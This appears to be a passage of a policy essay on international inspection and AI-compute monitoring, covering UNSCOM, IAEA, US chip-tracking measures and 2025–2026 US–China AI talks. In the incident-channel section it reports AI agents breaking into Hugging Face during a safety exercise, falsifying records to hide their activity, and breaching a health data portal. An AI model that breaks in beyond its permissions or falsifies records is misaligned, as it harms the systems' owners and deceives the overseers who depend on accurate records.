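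Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on steps towards resuming inspections. Later that month the UN sanctions that a 2015 nuclear agreement had lifted came back into force. On 20 November the agency's board demanded prompt information about Iran's enriched uranium and the bombed sites, and Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement over. Before the war, the agency had estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. In November it still could not verify where that uranium was, so the attacks had left other countries with less reliable information about the material that concerned them most.

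### When governments give inspectors secrets

Both Iraq and Iran objected to the inspectors' reliance on intelligence agencies. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, examines this reliance. If a government learns from a spy that a rival has a secret nuclear plant, publishing the evidence may expose the spy, but staying silent lets the rival go on building. As Coe and Vaynman summarise the danger of publicity, disclosure can make later cheating harder to detect and weaken other states' reasons for complying.

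A government can avoid making its evidence public by giving it to an international body that can keep it secret. The body's inspectors then visit the site and report what they saw there. Carnegie and Carson found that governments gave the IAEA more intelligence after it had strengthened its protection of such material, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The Cold War also ended in those years, among other changes, so better protection may not fully explain these results.

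They also recognise that a government that supplies tips gains quiet influence over the inspectors by choosing which violations they hear about. If the United States gave an AI monitoring body twenty accurate tips about Chinese data centres and none about its allies' data centres, the inspectors could handle every tip fairly and still spend their time in one country. China would see the pattern but could not check whether the tips were true, because the confidentiality that persuades the United States to share them would also keep the evidence from China.

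UNSCOM needed outside intelligence to find Iraq's hidden weapons, but the recordings of Saddam's guards went to three foreign governments, and UNSCOM could not control how those governments used them. An AI monitoring body could accept tips from any government without sending raw data back. It would then need its own analysts, which would be expensive, but states might accept this more readily than analysis by a rival.

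### What an announcement could have repaired

UNSCOM's most obvious weakness was its staffing. Governments lent it people and equipment, so an intelligence agency could place its own operative on a team. If UNSCOM had published a list of inspectors, Iraq would have learned their names but not who else was paying them. A permanent staff paid by the inspection body would be harder to infiltrate, but an agency could still recruit inspectors after they were hired. Iran's complaints show that a permanent staff does not end suspicion either.

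Better rules might have solved the problem of the hidden antennas. If Iraqi engineers had been free to examine every device and take samples apart, as Baker and colleagues propose for AI data centres, they would have had a fair chance of finding the antennas, and the Americans might not have risked installing them. By contrast, UNSCOM could not have announced its radio interception without warning the guards to change their codes or stop talking. It had to choose between giving an honest account of its methods and using one that might reveal concealed weapons, and it chose to intercept in secret.

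Iraq and Iran would still have feared attack even if inspectors had been completely honest about their staff and data. *Sanctions with Inspectors* compares a request for a list of former weapons sites to a request for a list of targets, and the December 1998 bombing of Iraq did hit suspected nuclear sites. In both cases, the states that pressed hardest for inspections were also the most likely to attack. Only those states could promise not to bomb an inspected site, and the watched state would have to judge whether to believe them.

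Ekéus later thought that UNSCOM's biggest problem was persuading Iraq that it would benefit from cooperating. His strategy could work only if the sanctions would end once Iraq had disarmed, and lifting them was politically impossible for American leaders. The inspectors could announce their own plans, but they had no power to promise sanctions relief.

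## Chip tracking and the US–China talks on AI, 2025–2026

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Since 2025, American officials and lawmakers have looked for better ways, both open and hidden, to learn where exported chips end up. China's reaction is the closest real-world evidence of how a watched state interprets the monitoring of AI compute, although a chip's location reveals little about what it is computing.

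### A public proposal to locate chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to include a way to check their location after they leave the United States. Its sponsors said openly that they wanted to stop the Chinese Communist Party from speeding up its AI development with American technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A House committee had concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, also favoured location verification.

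The bill did not specify a tracking method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and "pings", in which the chip signals its location.

A server can ping a chip and measure how long it takes to answer, using the timing method mentioned earlier. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would need about 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, so a chip in China could not pass for one near Singapore unless someone had extracted its secret key.

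This kind of timing can rule out a country but usually cannot identify a building, so it would be of little use for choosing targets to attack.

### China summons Nvidia

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with less computing power than its best chips, to comply with US export rules. The US government halted sales in April 2025, and in mid-July Nvidia announced that it expected to resume them. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

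In its public notice, the regulator gave two grounds for concern. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and positioning functions, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and switching them off remotely was mature. The notice did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer published a longer denial titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that building such features into chips would help hackers. He was also addressing people in Washington who wanted those features.

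The notice was right that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to reveal their location. But their bill had not passed, and Nvidia had designed the H20 before the bill was introduced, so it was weak evidence that the chips China was buying could be tracked. The notice also linked tracking with remote shutdown, which is far more dangerous because a rival could use it to stop a country's data centres in a crisis.

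Even if Nvidia's denial was true, it was hard to prove. The company could submit documents, but Harack and colleagues' warning about finished chips implies that no document could prove that an H20 had no hidden function.

### Trackers in the packaging

On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. According to a summary of the report, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025), the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation, to help build cases against smugglers. The shipments reportedly included servers from Dell and Super Micro with chips from Nvidia and AMD. Some trackers were as big as a smartphone and others much smaller, and they were typically hidden in the packaging.

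American law enforcement has used such devices for decades, and Nusca thought the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI were probably involved. But it was unclear who had installed the trackers, where or when, or whether the manufacturers knew. The report therefore made the covert monitoring ambiguous, because readers in China learned that the trackers existed but not who ran the operation or how extensive it was.

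The summons came 13 days before the report, so the report cannot have caused it. The trackers themselves might have, if the regulator already knew about them. Chinese resellers told Reuters that they routinely searched diverted servers for trackers, and a security service could have learned what they found. But the regulator's notice cited only what Americans had openly proposed or claimed. The regulator would have had good reason to mention any evidence of secret trackers, though it might have withheld it to protect a source. On the public record, the regulator was suspicious of openly proposed tracking before the secret trackers were reported.

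### Comparing the two reactions

China's public response to the hidden trackers was hostile, and its tone differed little from that of its response to announced monitoring. Within days of the Reuters report, the state news agency Xinhua published a commentary accusing the United States of turning the chip trade into a surveillance game.

Because the proposal was public, the Chinese regulator could question Nvidia about it, and Nvidia replied publicly within hours and at greater length within days. Officials in Beijing had no obvious person to ask about the trackers, because no agency had admitted to placing them.

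Two episodes in one summer are a poor basis for comparison, however, and in both the monitor was a rival enforcing its own export controls. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act said honestly that they wanted to keep computing power from China, so a Chinese official who concluded that the bill was hostile to China's AI industry understood it correctly. A neutral monitoring body would have no export controls to enforce, so its announcements might have a different effect, but the chip disputes do not show whether they would.

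The hidden trackers also followed smugglers, not the Chinese state. A tracker in a cardboard box shows where the box went, and the recipient throws the tracker away before the server is running. Finding one should alarm a government much less than finding spyware in a working data centre.

China had commercial reasons to criticize the H20, whatever it believed about backdoors. Its leaders want domestic companies to make the country's AI chips, and a security warning discourages customers from buying foreign ones. On 10 August 2025 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 outdated and bad for the environment as well as unsafe. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had also taken offence at US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had said America should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

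Later events fit the commercial explanation fairly well. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, a better chip that Washington was willing to license, because China was trying to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that China was probably many years behind. But fear of backdoors would reduce orders too, so the sales figures are consistent with either motive. Evidence that China had removed the Nvidia chips it already owned from its most sensitive sites would point more strongly to fear of backdoors, because removing them would be expensive and would do little for sales of new Chinese chips.

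Public statements are also a poor guide to what officials privately think. In the United States, for example, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for comment. Chinese officials may likewise have feared the H20 much less or much more than they claimed.

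### From optional software to a condition of business

Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025. Customers could choose to install it to monitor their chips, and the company stressed that it contained no kill switch.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved the Chip Security Act 42–0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the committee's version as light regulation. That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, existing security practices could be accepted, and the commerce secretary could waive some rules that would damage American competitiveness.

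The text did not require a shutdown mechanism, one of the two features that the Chinese regulator had complained about. But it gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and let the department choose among several kinds. It also told the department to study further safeguards against misuse of the chips. A foreign government reading the text would therefore not know which method it would face or what might follow.

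Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that one of the permitted methods is "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so an owner of smuggled chips could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, and the wording does not forbid surprise visits, but the objection is consistent with the inspection games described earlier. The Commerce Department could apply the lesson of those games by announcing how often auditors will come but not when.

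On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further than the committee's text, announcing that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors' locations so that the US government can audit them.

This monitoring is openly announced, and it does not contradict Nvidia's denial of August 2025, which concerned hidden functions and remote control. But a suspicious official could easily miss the distinction, because less than 16 months after promising "no spyware", the company was reporting chip locations for checks by a rival government. A watched state that sees a feature go from denied to optional to compulsory has some reason to wonder what comes next, even if every step was public.

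The bill was not yet law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version Eastland describes would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Two other measures were due to be included with it, one blocking sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and the other tightening controls on chipmaking machines.

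### Talks that began with suspicion

While Congress worked on the bill, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the meeting planned for September as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

Even this open invitation led to speculation about its real purpose. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. That claim is hard to test and was flattering to those who made it. They also expected more American controls, which came within two months.

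At their summit in Washington, which ended on 25 September, the leaders agreed on a dialogue to "exchange views" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese release, described in Wang's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), match closely on both points. However, the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese release used "artificial intelligence".

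Neither document mentions monitoring of training compute. The American fact sheet mentions arms control negotiations with Russia and China, but separately from the AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. That is the closest either government has come to discussing oversight of AI development. But a government can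 explain how it tests models without revealing which models it is training, how large they are or how they performed.

Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. To apply such a rule, a data centre must know who its customers are and sometimes how much computing power they use. American export controls therefore began to produce information about training compute in the same weeks that the two governments were discussing how to avoid misunderstandings. That information will come through a channel that China does not share.

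### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. While in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI. He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

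The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said in one sentence that the rule covered "any military decisions" by AI, and in another that it covered major military operations. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would fall under the first version but probably not the second. Xi's published remarks about human control were more general than either version.

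Nobody has explained how either country would check this promise. Counting the chips in a data centre would not help, because inspectors could not tell from the count who approves a missile launch. In the remarks AsiaOne reported, Bessent also argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

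### Why an incident notice is not monitoring

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested what kinds of problems might be reported through an incident channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

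Both could draw on recent events. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying records. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory accidentally disables an American hospital's computers. Investigators trace the attack to servers in China and may suspect the Chinese government. A call from Beijing in the first hour could prevent a dangerous mistake. But a government that had ordered the attack might make the same call, so the message alone should not convince anyone. It would be more persuasive if it came before the Americans had noticed the attack, or included records they could compare with their own.

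Routine monitoring would work differently at almost every step.

| | Incident channel | Routine monitoring of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| When a state shares information | After an accident or attack | On a schedule, and before large training runs |
| Who chooses what to share | Mostly the state that reports | Rules that both sides agreed in advance |
| What silence means | Nothing happened, nobody noticed, or someone decided not to call | A missing report, which is itself a violation |
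| Which mistake it can correct | A false belief about one event | A false belief about what a rival is training |

Under the arrangement of September 2026, a laboratory could train a model of any size without informing the other country, as long as nothing went wrong. The channel also puts no foreign inspectors or sensors in data centres, so a state has little monitoring to misread. This probably made the channel easier to agree on, but it also means the channel will provide little evidence on how states would interpret inspectors, even if it works well.

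A government can report only the AI incidents it knows about. Triolo told VOA that each country would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, an accurate notice failed inside the government that received it. An AI notice could fail earlier, if a company delayed telling its own government.

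Incident reports could also raise some of the same fears as monitoring. A useful report might name the model, describe how it escaped its controls and list the weaknesses it exploited, all of which a rival could learn from. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend partly on how well both sides protect sensitive information. If the two countries handled each other's reports discreetly for several years, each would have some evidence of how the other treats secrets about AI, which neither has now.

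### Where the two governments stand on oversight

The United States opposes giving any international body authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to establish central control over the technology. Trump's stance in Shenzhen was consistent with that. His administration prefers direct arrangements with Beijing and monitors exported chips under US law.

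China supports international institutions much more warmly than the United States does, and it hosts the new AI organisation in Shanghai. But nothing China agreed to in 2026 would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China's idea of a fair relationship includes respect for sovereignty and for each side's chosen path of development, and that neither country should pursue "unilateral absolute advantages".

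American chip tracking fails that test, because China has no comparable way to follow chips inside the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union came to tolerate each other's satellites in the 1960s partly because both had them. A reciprocal system, in which each country declared its large training runs to the other, would fit Wang Yi's principles better than the Chip Security Act does. Neither government has publicly proposed such a system, and China might refuse one to protect its secrets.
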